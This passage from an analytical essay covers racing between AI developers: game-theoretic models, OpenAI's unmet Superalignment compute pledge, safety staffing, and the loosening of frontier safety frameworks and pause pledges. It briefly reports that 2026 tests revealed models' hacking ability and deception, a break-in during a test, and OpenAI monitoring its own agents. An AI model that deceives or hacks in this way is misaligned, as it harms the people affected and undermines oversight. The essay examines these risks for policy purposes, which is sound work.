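| One releases alone | 26 | −2 | −44 |
| The other waits | 9 | 7 | 4 |
| **What competing firms do** | **Both release** | **Both wait** | **Both wait** |
| **What earns them most in total** | Both wait | At least one releases | Both wait |

In the first column the firms are in a prisoner's dilemma like the one between hasty and careful developers, and they release too early. In the middle column the dilemma is reversed. A firm that waits while its rival releases earns 7, because it enters the market only if the rival's system proves safe. The rival takes all the risk and loses 2. So both firms wait and earn 0.9 each, although they would earn 2.5 each if both released. At 80% the danger is so great that a firm that releases early loses money whatever its rival does.

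Test quality differs between these columns as well as danger, and with ρ = 1 it determines which mistake is possible. Good tests leave little to learn from a rival, so they favour a race. Choi and colleagues also varied test quality and correlation together, with *L* = 1 and equally important periods. They assumed that when two outcomes are stable, the firms settle on the one that is better for both. For *k* = 0.7, their conditions give these ranges:

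- Between a 50% and a 58% chance that a system is unsafe, some combinations of test quality and correlation produce a race to the bottom.
- Between 58% and 73%, some combinations produce too little early release.
- Above 73%, nobody releases early, and the firms would decide the same if they acted together.

Below 50%, early release is worthwhile even without a competitor. A larger first-mover advantage widens the range in which a race can occur, up to a limit of 67%. More closely correlated risks make a race more likely within that range.

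"Too little" release here means less than would maximize the firms' combined profit. The public may be better off if the firms wait, because an unsafe system can do far more damage than its maker has to pay for. When that damage is large, Choi and colleagues find that society generally does best if neither firm releases early. They suggest raising liability in line with the harm, reducing the first-mover advantage and making the firms' technologies less alike. They think direct regulation may be necessary where fear of missing out drives the race.

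The model fits the general direction of events. Developers held back more of their main models in 2026, when tests revealed serious hacking ability and deception, than in the years when the risk from a faulty chatbot was mainly embarrassment for its developer. The advantage of releasing first may also be small, since rivals often catch up within weeks. But there is little sign that any developer waited to learn from a competitor's release. The reasons OpenAI and Anthropic gave came from their own tests and accidents. They also found a compromise that the model leaves out, releasing a dangerous system first to the organisations that can repair the weaknesses it finds.

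A more serious problem is that testing is harmless in the racing model, where a firm that waits risks only its market share. But the Hugging Face break-in happened during a test, so a developer that delays a launch to run more tests may still endanger others.

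## Did spending on safety fall as competition grew?

Withholding a finished model means giving up sales, but safety research competes more directly with speed because it uses staff and computing power that could go into building the next model. Developers' total spending on safety has very probably grown since 2023. Whether safety's share of their resources has grown or shrunk is unknown, because frontier developers do not regularly publish how they divide them. In the best-documented case, OpenAI promised its safety researchers a fixed amount of computing power and, according to several insiders, did not deliver it.

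### A race in which firms split their resources

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which raises its chance of building AGI first, and safety, which slows the firm down but lowers the risk of "doom", a catastrophe that hits every firm.

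In the model, when a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, more of it goes to speed and AGI becomes more dangerous. If there are fewer firms than a critical number, each expects to gain from the arrival of AGI, but if there are more, each expects to lose and races anyway. Dziuda explains in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it lowers the risk of doom when the number of firms is below the critical number and raises the risk when it is above.

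An invented example, simpler than the economists' model, reproduces these results. Each of *n* firms has resources *R* and devotes a share *z* of them to speed. It reaches AGI at a rate of *zR* per year, and its AGI then causes doom with probability *z*. Success is worth 1 to the winner and nothing to the others, while doom costs every firm *D*. When AGI arrives, a typical firm expects

*A* = (1 − *z*)/*n* − *zD*

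The prize is divided by *n* because only one firm wins it. The cost of doom is not, because every firm suffers it. If firms discount the future at a rate *r*, the race is worth this much to each of them today:

*U* = *A* × *nzR*/(*r* + *nzR*)

Suppose one firm moves a little from safety to speed. For each unit of extra speed it gains 1 − *z*(1 + *D*), the value of reaching AGI itself. It loses *z*(1 + *D*) because its own AGI becomes more dangerous, and it gives up *U* because the race may now end sooner. In equilibrium the gain equals the two losses:

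1 − 2*z*(1 + *D*) = *U*

*A* and *U* are both zero at the critical number of firms, which gives *n* = 2 + 1/*D*. If doom is as bad as winning is good, *D* is 1 and the critical number is three firms. If doom is ten times as bad, even three firms race at an expected loss.

The table assumes *D* = 1 and total resources of 10*r*, so only the number of firms sharing them changes. The last column doubles every firm's resources.

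| Firms | Share spent on speed (= risk of doom) | Value to each firm when AGI arrives | Risk of doom with doubled resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.5% | 0.71 | 11.6% |
| 2 | 22.1% | 0.17 | 21.4% |
| 3 | 25.0% | 0 | 25.0% |
| 5 | 27.3% | −0.13 | 27.8% |
| 10 | 29.1% | −0.22 | 29.9% |

In the model, extra competitors make each firm hastier because it has less to lose if the race ends early. Doubling resources makes the race end sooner. When there are two firms, they expect to gain from the end of the race, so they spend a larger share of their resources on safety. With five, each firm expects a loss, mostly from its rivals' AGI, and tries harder to finish first. The percentages follow from the assumption that risk equals the share spent on speed, so they don't show how real companies would divide their spending.

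The fourth row also shows that total spending on safety can mislead, because each firm could truthfully announce a record while the risk of doom rises. When five firms double their resources, their spending on safety almost doubles, but the risk rises slightly because safety gets a smaller share of those resources.

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models players who compete through an unsafe activity that threatens all of them if it passes an unknown threshold. Having at least two competitors creates the danger, but further ones make the players less reckless. In other models of this kind, extra competitors make things worse. The effect of adding competitors therefore depends on how the danger arises, which nobody knows for AI.

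The result that developers race even at an expected loss looks more robust because *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches a similar one with different assumptions. It also cites work by Growiec and Prettner (2025) in which individuals become more impatient as existential risk rises and therefore invest less in reducing it. If managers react the same way, rising risk could shrink safety budgets even without a rival.

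UChicago Harris reports that extra resources may improve safety when there are few firms, so Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain, which is a less obvious policy than taxing computing power. A firm that credibly commits to caution should also lead its rivals to slow down, which can leave all of them better off.

The model's clearest case is a fixed pool of resources split among more firms, which does not match the years since 2023. The number of developers near the frontier jumped in 2024 but has not risen steadily since, while the industry's total resources have multiplied. The model therefore gives a reason to expect a smaller safety share in 2024, but its prediction for later years depends on whether the industry is above the critical number.

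### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out, within four years, how to control AI much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led it. OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to this problem over the four years.

Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never received anything close to the computing power OpenAI had promised it. About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told the magazine that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for more. OpenAI had not specified whether the team would get an equal portion each year or most of it at the end, so the company could have argued that it had until 2027 to deliver. But OpenAI dissolved the team that month, after Sutskever and Leike resigned, and moved the remaining members to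 other groups.

Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sam Altman agreed that OpenAI had a lot more to do and said the company was committed to doing it. This is unusually strong evidence because the complaint came from the person in charge of the work and the chief executive did not dispute it.

The timing fits the racing models. Leike said the difficulties arose in the previous few months, when Anthropic had caught up with GPT-4 and OpenAI was preparing GPT-4o. But the team might have struggled for resources even without competitors, because Sutskever, who led it, had joined the board members who briefly removed Altman as chief executive in November 2023. Leike's complaint about "products" also fits a shortage of chips for OpenAI's own customers.

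OpenAI promised safety research 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, so even if kept, the promise would not have guaranteed a fifth of the company's total for long. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, wrote in January 2026 that its computing capacity had grown from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025. A fifth of the 2023 capacity is 0.04 gigawatts, or about 2% of the 2025 capacity. The true share would be somewhat higher if "secured" included chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received. To keep safety's share at a fifth, OpenAI would have had to increase the amount more than ninefold in two years.

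### Teams, staff and papers

OpenAI closed other teams besides Superalignment. In October 2024 it closed its AGI Readiness team, which advised on how prepared the company and the world were for artificial general intelligence. In February 2026 it disbanded the Mission Alignment team, which it had created in September 2024. Microsoft eliminated its ethics and society team in March 2023, while it was putting OpenAI's models into its products, but said it had expanded similar work elsewhere in the company.

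After a company closes a safety team, the work may continue under another name. By the summer of 2026, OpenAI had told the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) that it had multiple teams focused mainly on technical safety research. It named eight subteams and projects, on subjects such as interpretability (studying what happens inside a model) and automating alignment research. Staff who leave may also continue the work for a competitor, as Leike did when he joined Anthropic within weeks of resigning from OpenAI.

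Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune in August 2024 that the number of people at the company working on the long-term safety of AGI had fallen from about 30 to about 16. OpenAI had roughly 770 employees in November 2023 and, according to the New York Times, about 1,700 by September 2024. If Kokotajlo's count is right, the share of staff working on long-term safety fell from about 4% to about 1%.

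This is the closest evidence to a measured fall in the share of staff working on safety, but it has obvious weaknesses. Kokotajlo had resigned because of doubts about OpenAI's conduct, and the count left out people who worked on the safety of current products. Many of the new employees were probably in sales or support, so the ratio of safety researchers to capability researchers may have fallen less than safety's share of all staff.

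Google DeepMind, by contrast, expanded its AGI safety and alignment group by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% so far in 2024, according to an August 2024 post by three of the group's researchers, Rohin Shah, Seb Farquhar and Anca Dragan. Google was hiring these safety researchers while trying to catch OpenAI. The post did not include growth figures for the rest of Google DeepMind, so it does not show whether the group's share of staff rose.

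Two years later, a Future of Life Institute survey still produced almost no figures. The institute asked companies roughly how many full-time technical staff their safety teams had. Of the five companies that returned the survey, only the Chinese developer Z.ai gave a number, "10+", and its team worked on immediate product safety, such as preventing jailbreaks. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta gave no number. xAI did not answer the survey, and the institute found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team.

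Counts of published research are easier to obtain but harder to interpret. Researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, found 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. A falling count could mean that a company does less safety research, or that it now keeps more of its findings from rivals. A rising count may reflect a change of format rather than an increase in researchers. OpenAI, for example, started a blog in December 2025 for safety research still in progress, and told the Future of Life Institute that it had sped up its sharing of such work.

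### Money and computing power in 2026

The monitoring that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the work it covers, or about a sixth of the combined total. If OpenAI monitored most of its research this way, the monitoring would use far more computing power than Superalignment is known to have received. OpenAI did not disclose how much of its computing power goes to monitored work.

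This spending grew while OpenAI and Anthropic were evenly matched, which is evidence against a simple link between close competition and smaller safety budgets. But the increase followed the accident at Hugging Face, and OpenAI has good selfish reasons to pay for monitoring, which protects the company from its own agents as well as protecting outsiders.

The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that is part of OpenAI's ownership structure, has made a larger commitment of an initial $25 billion to curing disease and to "AI resilience", which includes independent testing and basic safety research. In March 2026 it promised to invest at least $1 billion of this within a year, but did not set how much would go to AI. The money could greatly help researchers outside the company, but it does not show that OpenAI has shifted resources from speed to safety, because grants to outsiders need not take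 any chips or engineers away from its next model.

Steven Adler has questioned whether OpenAI still gives test versions of its best models extra training in dangerous subjects. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it did not do this for GPT-5.5. It tested versions of the model that do not refuse dangerous requests, and considered this sufficient because outsiders cannot download GPT-5.5 and retrain it. It did give the extra training to its open-weight models, which anyone can retrain. The explanation is reasonable, but the work OpenAI left out was again expensive and of a kind that customers never see.

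Anthropic's legal structure permits it to spend more on safety than its shareholders might like, but does not set a minimum. The company explains in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for its stock-market listing, that it must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people affected by its conduct and against its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. A body of trustees with no financial stake in the company can generally elect most of its directors.

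Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought that the company had played down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to pay for safety, to sound like a normal business. In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's core plan is to use AI to speed up the development of better AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. Anthropic is thus describing to investors the same incentive that appears in the racing models. But a prospectus is written to sell shares and satisfy lawyers, so it may be a poor guide to how Anthropic divides its budget.

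Safety spending can rise in dollars while falling as a share of the total. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had $131 billion on hand and roughly $800 billion of commitments to buy computing power. One percent of those commitments is $8 billion, so Anthropic could cut safety's share severely and still spend more on it than the whole field did a few years ago. Anthropic's cash also suggests that money is not the scarce resource in this race. Mowshowitz expects the company to need still more computing power, and good researchers are limited in number too, so a budget in dollars would leave out much of the competition for both.

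### What counts as spending on safety?

Some safety work makes a product more valuable. The classic example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's comparisons of a model's answers to train it to give the kind they prefer. OpenAI presented this in 2022 as alignment research. People preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger, and the method later made ChatGPT usable. Competition would encourage this spending, since cutting it would make a company's product worse.

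Businesses will pay for much of what safety teams do now, such as keeping agents within their instructions and making models resist manipulation. But research that makes models more useful can also speed up the race, and some critics doubt that it should count as safety work. Other safety work earns almost nothing, such as checking whether a model would sabotage research that nobody outside the company will see.

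If a company counts work on product reliability as safety spending, its reported safety share can rise while the share it spends on preventing catastrophes falls. Suppose it spends 1,000 units, including 40 on preventing catastrophes and 60 on reliability, and reports a safety share of 10%. Two years later it spends 3,000 units, including 60 on preventing catastrophes and 390 on reliability, and reports 15%. The share spent on preventing catastrophes has halved from 4% to 2%, although the amount has grown.

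Companies' financial accounts do not show whether spending on safety fell. American accounting rules require a company to disclose its total spending on research and development, but not how much of it was for safety. The same engineer may work on safety and capabilities in one week, and one training run may make a model both safer and more capable, so companies would have to decide for themselves what counts as safety spending. Each has an interest in defining it broadly.

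The speed-or-safety model leaves out the computing power that goes to serving customers. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a developer that divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. If customers take a growing part, safety's share of the total falls even when safety research keeps pace with capability research. For instance, if a developer goes from 50% on capability research and 5% on safety to 30% and 3%, safety's share falls by two-fifths, but the developer still spends a tenth as much computing power on safety as on capability research. This ratio is closer to what the racing models are about than safety's share of the total is.

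Safety also does not rise in proportion to spending. In Gan's illustrative scenario, raising every developer's safety share from an assumed 5% to 25% makes safety knowledge accumulate only about 1.6 times as fast and lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 54%. These numbers are assumptions, not measurements, but they illustrate why a safety budget should not be treated as the safety level *s*.

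### Figures that would settle the question

The public record lacks, for each frontier developer since 2023, the computing power and technical staff devoted to safety and the totals to compare them with. Four categories would separate most of what matters:

| Use of resources | Examples |
|---|---|
| Serving customers | Running chatbots and agents |
| Capability research | Training stronger models, experiments on new methods |
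| Safety work that customers value | Making models more reliable, blocking misuse of current products |
| Safety work that customers would not notice | Tests for rare catastrophic behaviour, research on controlling future models |

Developers would need to publish safety spending as both amounts and percentages, and recalculate earlier years whenever they changed a definition. Work that fits two categories could have its own line. Quarterly figures would be far better than annual ones, because the gap between leading developers has sometimes closed within ten weeks. Publishing planned figures alongside actual ones would also help, since a company may promise its safety team computing power and then refuse the team's requests, as OpenAI reportedly did.

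An outside evaluator would have to check the numbers, as METR had planned to do at Anthropic. A developer could show the evaluator its detailed records and publish only the totals for each category. Rivals would learn little from those totals about how to build a better model, but outsiders could compare the last category's share with the gap between the leading developers.

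## Did safety frameworks become weaker, and did developers copy one another?

Outsiders rarely see a developer's safety budget, but they can compare successive versions of its safety framework. From September 2023 to early 2025, several developers published pause pledges, promises to stop developing or releasing a model if its safeguards were inadequate for its dangers. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have since loosened their promises, in some cases by making them depend on what rivals do. In the same revisions, they agreed to watch for more dangers and publish more about them. They probably learned from one another's frameworks, although an international agreement and new laws explain part of the timing.

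### How the pledges spread

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), on 19 September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research non-profit in London, explains that the original policy's pledge to pause covered both development and release.

OpenAI followed Anthropic 90 days later with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*. The framework rated the risk from each model as low, medium, high or critical, both before and after safeguards. OpenAI would release a model only if the risk after safeguards was medium or lower, and would continue developing it only if that risk was high or lower. Google DeepMind (2024) published its first Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024, eight months after Anthropic's.

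Later that month, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set. Meta (2025) cited these commitments when it published its first framework on 3 February 2025. Google DeepMind (2025) published the second version of its framework the next day, and Microsoft and Amazon published their first frameworks that month. By October 2025, thirteen organisations, including xAI, had a framework, according to *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025).

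The first two followers fit Anthropic's hope of a race to the top, since nobody had yet set them a deadline. The cluster in February 2025 is weaker evidence of such a race, because those companies did have a deadline.

### What the later versions changed

The main changes are in four documents: OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* of April 2026. The table pairs each company's earlier and later wording.

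| Company and date | Operative words |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2023 | "Only models with a post-mitigation score of 'medium' or below can be deployed" |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | If a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, "we could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require" |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | A "commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards" |
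| Anthropic, February 2026 | Anthropic will delay "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead" |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | If safeguards may not suffice, the response "may involve putting deployment or further development on hold" |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Whether a risk is acceptable depends partly on "what capabilities and mitigations are available on other publicly available models" |
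| Meta, February 2025 | If a model reaches the critical threshold and Meta cannot reduce the risk, "we will stop development" |
| Meta, April 2026 | Meta will continue development "only if catastrophic risks are within acceptable levels" |

When OpenAI revised its framework, Fortune (2025) highlighted the loss of the "medium" rule and reported that experts were split over the new version. Dropping that rule changed less than it seems to, because the old and new tests for release are similar. The old rule concerned the risk left after safeguards, so OpenAI could already release a model with dangerous abilities if its safeguards were good enough. The new ratings describe a model's abilities before safeguards, and OpenAI may release a model rated "High" once its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

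The provision about rivals was new. To use it, OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the rival has done and conclude that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival.

OpenAI loosened its testing rules with less publicity. In 2023 it had promised to test models during training, including whenever effective computing power (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) more than doubled. Under the 2025 version, it tests models before release, and during development only if its forecasts justify it. The essay *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* found the new version clearer and much better on the danger of misaligned models inside the company. But it objected that the framework committed OpenAI to little, because it did not specify how sure the company had to be that its safeguards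 worked.

Google DeepMind's passage on responding to dangerous models no longer mentions putting anything on hold. The company still requires an acceptable level of risk before further development or release, but it decides what is acceptable. The Deep Think dispute of February 2026 centred on a rule that called for new evaluations after any material improvement. Two months later, Google DeepMind changed the rule to require a full assessment only if the improvement is material and the company believes it could undermine its reasons for accepting the model's risks. The new wording would make Google's handling of Deep Think easier to defend.

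Meta's old pledge was firm but would rarely have applied. A model reached the critical threshold only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, meaning that the scenario would not occur without that model. If a rival's model could do the same damage, Meta had no duty to stop. In a close race, several developers usually have similar models, so the pledge would not have applied when competition was fiercest.

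In 2026, Meta widened the trigger to include models whose continued development could "substantially contribute" to such a scenario. The framework's table of thresholds uses the vague phrase "acceptable levels", but a later passage is stricter and allows development to continue only after safeguards have cut the risk to moderate or lower. Meta replaced a clear promise that seldom applied with a less clear one that applies more often, so it is hard to call the change a simple weakening.

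### Anthropic's promise to delay while it leads

Anthropic made the plainest change. Version 3.0 of its policy took effect on 24 February 2026 and contains commitments for three situations:

- If Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment ends if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
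- If all competitors with such models can make a strong case that theirs are safe, Anthropic will match or exceed their precautions, and will delay until it can.
- If a competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to do so, but will not necessarily delay.

None of these commitments covers the central case in the racing models, in which an equally capable rival is careless. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause in any circumstances and would "strongly consider" doing so even where the commitments did not apply, but it did not promise to pause.

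In the first commitment, Anthropic promises full caution when it has a large lead. This resembles the 2013 model's rule, *s* = Δ/*e*, under which a leader that is far enough ahead takes every precaution. In the model, however, caution declines gradually as the lead shrinks, while Anthropic's promise to delay ends all at once.

Other promises apply regardless of the gap. Anthropic committed to maintaining its protections against its models helping with chemical and biological weapons, and to publishing regular reports on the risks from its models. In the racing model, the leader has no such minimum and takes no precautions when the gap is zero.

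The promise to delay would also seldom apply. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* counted a model as highly capable if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. Version 3.4, from July 2026, narrowed this definition. A model does not cross the threshold if AI tools make research dramatically faster but overall progress stays steady because other sources of progress are slowing. Anthropic explained that it wanted to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement, whereas in this case the trend might simply continue. Even if a model crossed the threshold, the promise would apply only if Anthropic had clear evidence that no competitor was close. It could hardly have had such evidence in August 2026, when the nearest rival was about three weeks behind.

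In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI made almost the opposite promise. It said it would stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence first. In the 2013 model, such a merger would remove a competitor and most of the enmity, so a small gap between developers would lead to more safety. The Charter left OpenAI to judge whether a rival was careful enough and close enough, and suggested a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger. OpenAI was still competing with Anthropic in late November 2026, when the two were level.

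### The argument for depending on rivals

Anthropic defended the change by arguing that a one-sided pause could make the world less safe, because less careful developers would take the lead and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. It admitted that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

The argument doesn't depend on selfishness. Suppose the leader in the 2013 model has no enmity and cares only about avoiding a disaster. Its rival is Δ behind and will choose a safety level of *t* whatever the leader does. The leader wins only if its own safety level is below *t* + Δ. With a gap of 0.2 and a rival at 0.3, it can choose a safety level just under 0.5 and still win, with a chance of disaster slightly over 50%. If it takes every precaution, it loses, and the rival's AI causes a disaster with a probability of 70%. Even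 this leader should therefore take more care when its lead is larger, because it can do so and still win.

The weak point is the assumption that the leader knows what its rival will do. If the rival was actually going to take every precaution, the leader could have done the same, and there would have been no risk of disaster whoever won. By assuming the worst, the leader has created an avoidable 50% risk.

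Williams and colleagues explain why such a mistake would be easy to make. Before lowering its safeguards, a company has to judge whether a rival's model is really as dangerous as its own, whether the rival's safeguards are really weaker, and whether matching those weaker safeguards would leave total risk about the same. Rivals keep many safeguards secret, and companies struggle to assess even their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could not yet tell whether the model had crossed the threshold for stricter protections, so it applied them as a precaution.

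The total risk may rise even if the company judges its rival correctly. A criminal may not know about the rival's unprotected model, or may get more help from two models than from one. Accidents such as bad health advice increase with the number of users exposed. For loss of control, Williams and colleagues give the example of a model with a 1% chance of causing it, and note that a second such model could double the risk. If the chances are independent, ten such models carry a combined risk of 9.6%, although each developer could truthfully call its own addition small.

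Anthropic also had reasons other than competition to loosen its pause pledge. Its danger thresholds had proved much more ambiguous than it expected, and governments had been slow to act. Some safeguards for the most capable models were also beyond the ability of any single company. For example, the research organisation RAND had described the highest level of security, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible". A strict pledge might therefore have stopped Anthropic indefinitely even without a rival, and the racing models do not include this possibility. Loosening the pledge may also have made the company's judgments more honest, since Karnofsky had complained that the old framework pressured staff to declare models harmless.

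These are good reasons to change the policy, but only the argument about careless rivals explains why Anthropic's duty to delay should end when it loses its lead. Ambiguous tests and impossible requirements are reasons to set clearer thresholds and achievable requirements instead.

### Signs of copying

The provisions about rivals predate the 2026 rewrite. Williams and colleagues trace them to Anthropic's first policy, which allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. On 15 October 2024, Anthropic broadened this, writing that if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". Google DeepMind wrote on 4 February 2025 that whether it adopted its own protocols might depend on whether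 others in the field adopted similar ones. OpenAI added its own provision on 15 April 2025.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's texts both allow the company to lower its safeguards if a rival passes a threshold without matching ones, and both require a public admission. OpenAI has to announce the adjustment, while Anthropic had to acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to act. OpenAI also promised to remain safer than the rival, a limit that Anthropic did not set. The similarity looks more like borrowing an idea than copying a text.

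A footnote to version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework is direct evidence that the companies read one another's frameworks. It cites pages on Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks as part of the wider discussion that informed that version. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve frameworks and finds shared components, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The comparison also makes it easier for a company to borrow from its rivals.

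But some changes went in opposite directions. In April 2025, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a catastrophic risk, saying it did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm. Google DeepMind later added harmful manipulation to the risks it tracks. In September 2025, five months after OpenAI introduced its provision about rivals, Google DeepMind deleted the sentence that made its whole framework depend on other developers, though it kept some narrower comparisons with other models.

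Developers' stated reasons do not settle whether they copied one another. No company has said it loosened its framework because a competitor had done so first. As of October 2025, according to Williams and colleagues, none had mentioned competitive disadvantage in its framework, although safeguards are costly and slow to build. Anthropic came much closer in February 2026, when it made competition its main argument.

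The order in which companies loosened their promises fits the 2013 racing model in one respect. The model predicts that the second team will plan to take less care than the leader, and Anthropic and Google, which were both behind OpenAI in October 2024, loosened their promises before OpenAI did. But three dates are weak evidence. The cluster of revisions between February and April 2026 is even harder to interpret because companies were also preparing for new laws.

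### The reviewers' finding on pause pledges

In July 2026, the seven independent reviewers for the Future of Life Institute concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all "weakened or voided" pledges to pause on their own if their models approached specified limits. The institute noted that some of the companies had cited conditions that depended on competitors. The reviewers thought this had undermined safety frameworks throughout the industry. The institute recommended that Anthropic and Google DeepMind reverse their retreat from the pause commitments. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* pointed out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns.

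The companies' own texts support the finding for Anthropic and, to a lesser degree, for Google DeepMind. Meta is a mixed case because it widened the range of models that its pledge covers. OpenAI weakened its rules by allowing itself to adjust them in response to rivals, but the 2025 version still required it to "halt further development" of a model with Critical abilities until it had specified adequate safeguards. In August 2026, two months after the institute stopped collecting evidence, OpenAI restricted its work on Astra when it could not rule out Critical abilities, which suggests that a weakened pledge can still affect what a company does.

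One reviewer, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, went further and wrote that companies now planned to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". None of the four frameworks contains such a plan. OpenAI may lower its safeguards only if it believes the overall risk will not rise meaningfully, and Google DeepMind still requires an acceptable level of risk. Russell's claim is more reasonable as a prediction, because each company judges its own compliance and has an interest in finding that it complied.

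The same revisions also made several rules stricter:

| Company | Stricter rules |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Separate category for AI that improves itself; report on safeguards against misalignment in some cases |
| Anthropic | Risk report every three to six months; outside review in some cases |
| Google DeepMind | Earlier thresholds for some dangers; stronger security against insiders and well-resourced criminals |
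| Meta | Loss of control added to the tracked risks; published report for each major release |

Anthropic must obtain an outside review only if a report covers a highly capable model and the company has removed important information from the public version. In April 2026, it also gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, the power to request a review and approve the reviewers. But in July, Anthropic stopped promising to show the complete report to all staff with regular clearance and instead guaranteed access to at least 200 employees, citing the sensitivity of some information.

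Google DeepMind's additions were more demanding. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, by a GovAI staff member, calls the update a meaningful improvement because it deals with some risks before they become severe and requires measures such as background checks and round-the-clock response to security incidents. But Google did not specify who could block a release or when outside experts would take part.

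Most of the new rules slow a developer less than a pause would, because a company can write a risk report while it trains its next model. Replacing promises to stop development with promises to report risks is therefore roughly what the racing models predict, since in those models competitors give up the precautions that slow them most. Google's security measures fit that explanation less well, because strict access controls can also slow researchers down.

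### What the law requires

Some of the voluntary promises have become law. Anthropic cites California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act as examples of governments starting to require developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. These requirements are the best evidence that the early frameworks encouraged something more durable than voluntary promises. A developer covered by them can no longer save time by going without a framework, as Meta could until 2025.

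The legal minimum concerns whether a company has a framework more than how strict the framework is. Anthropic replaced its pause pledge less than two months after California's SB 53 took effect, so the law evidently did not stop companies from changing promises they had already made. The Future of Life Institute found that five companies published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but these still sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear authority to make decisions.

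Two companies have also separated their legal duties from their voluntary promises. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework that explains how it meets the Californian and European requirements. Its Preparedness Framework remains the basis of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework. Google DeepMind has kept a single document, which the GovAI staff member preferred. A company with two documents can loosen the voluntary one without changing the legal one. A regulator may also find it harder to enforce promises that appear only in the voluntary document.

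Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, blames the companies for the shortage of stronger rules. He argued in Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* that the race might not have escalated if the companies had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law. A law that applied to every competitor would also address Anthropic's objection to pausing alone.

Such a law would have to specify whether a company may justify its risks by citing a competitor's. Williams and colleagues found the European rules unclear on this. The code appears to let a developer compare its protection against theft with that of openly available models, but it is less clear whether it allows the same comparison for safeguards against harmful behaviour. Williams and colleagues doubt that an aviation regulator would let an airline lower its safety standards because a competitor had caused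 more deaths.

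## Who takes less care, the leader or those behind?

When Anthropic loosened its pause pledge, it argued that less careful developers would take the lead if it paused. Most of the evidence on real companies supports the view that those behind are less careful. The developers with the best models generally test more, disclose more and build stronger safeguards than those that trail them, although xAI is a clear exception and Google a partial one. It is much less clear that being behind makes a company careless.

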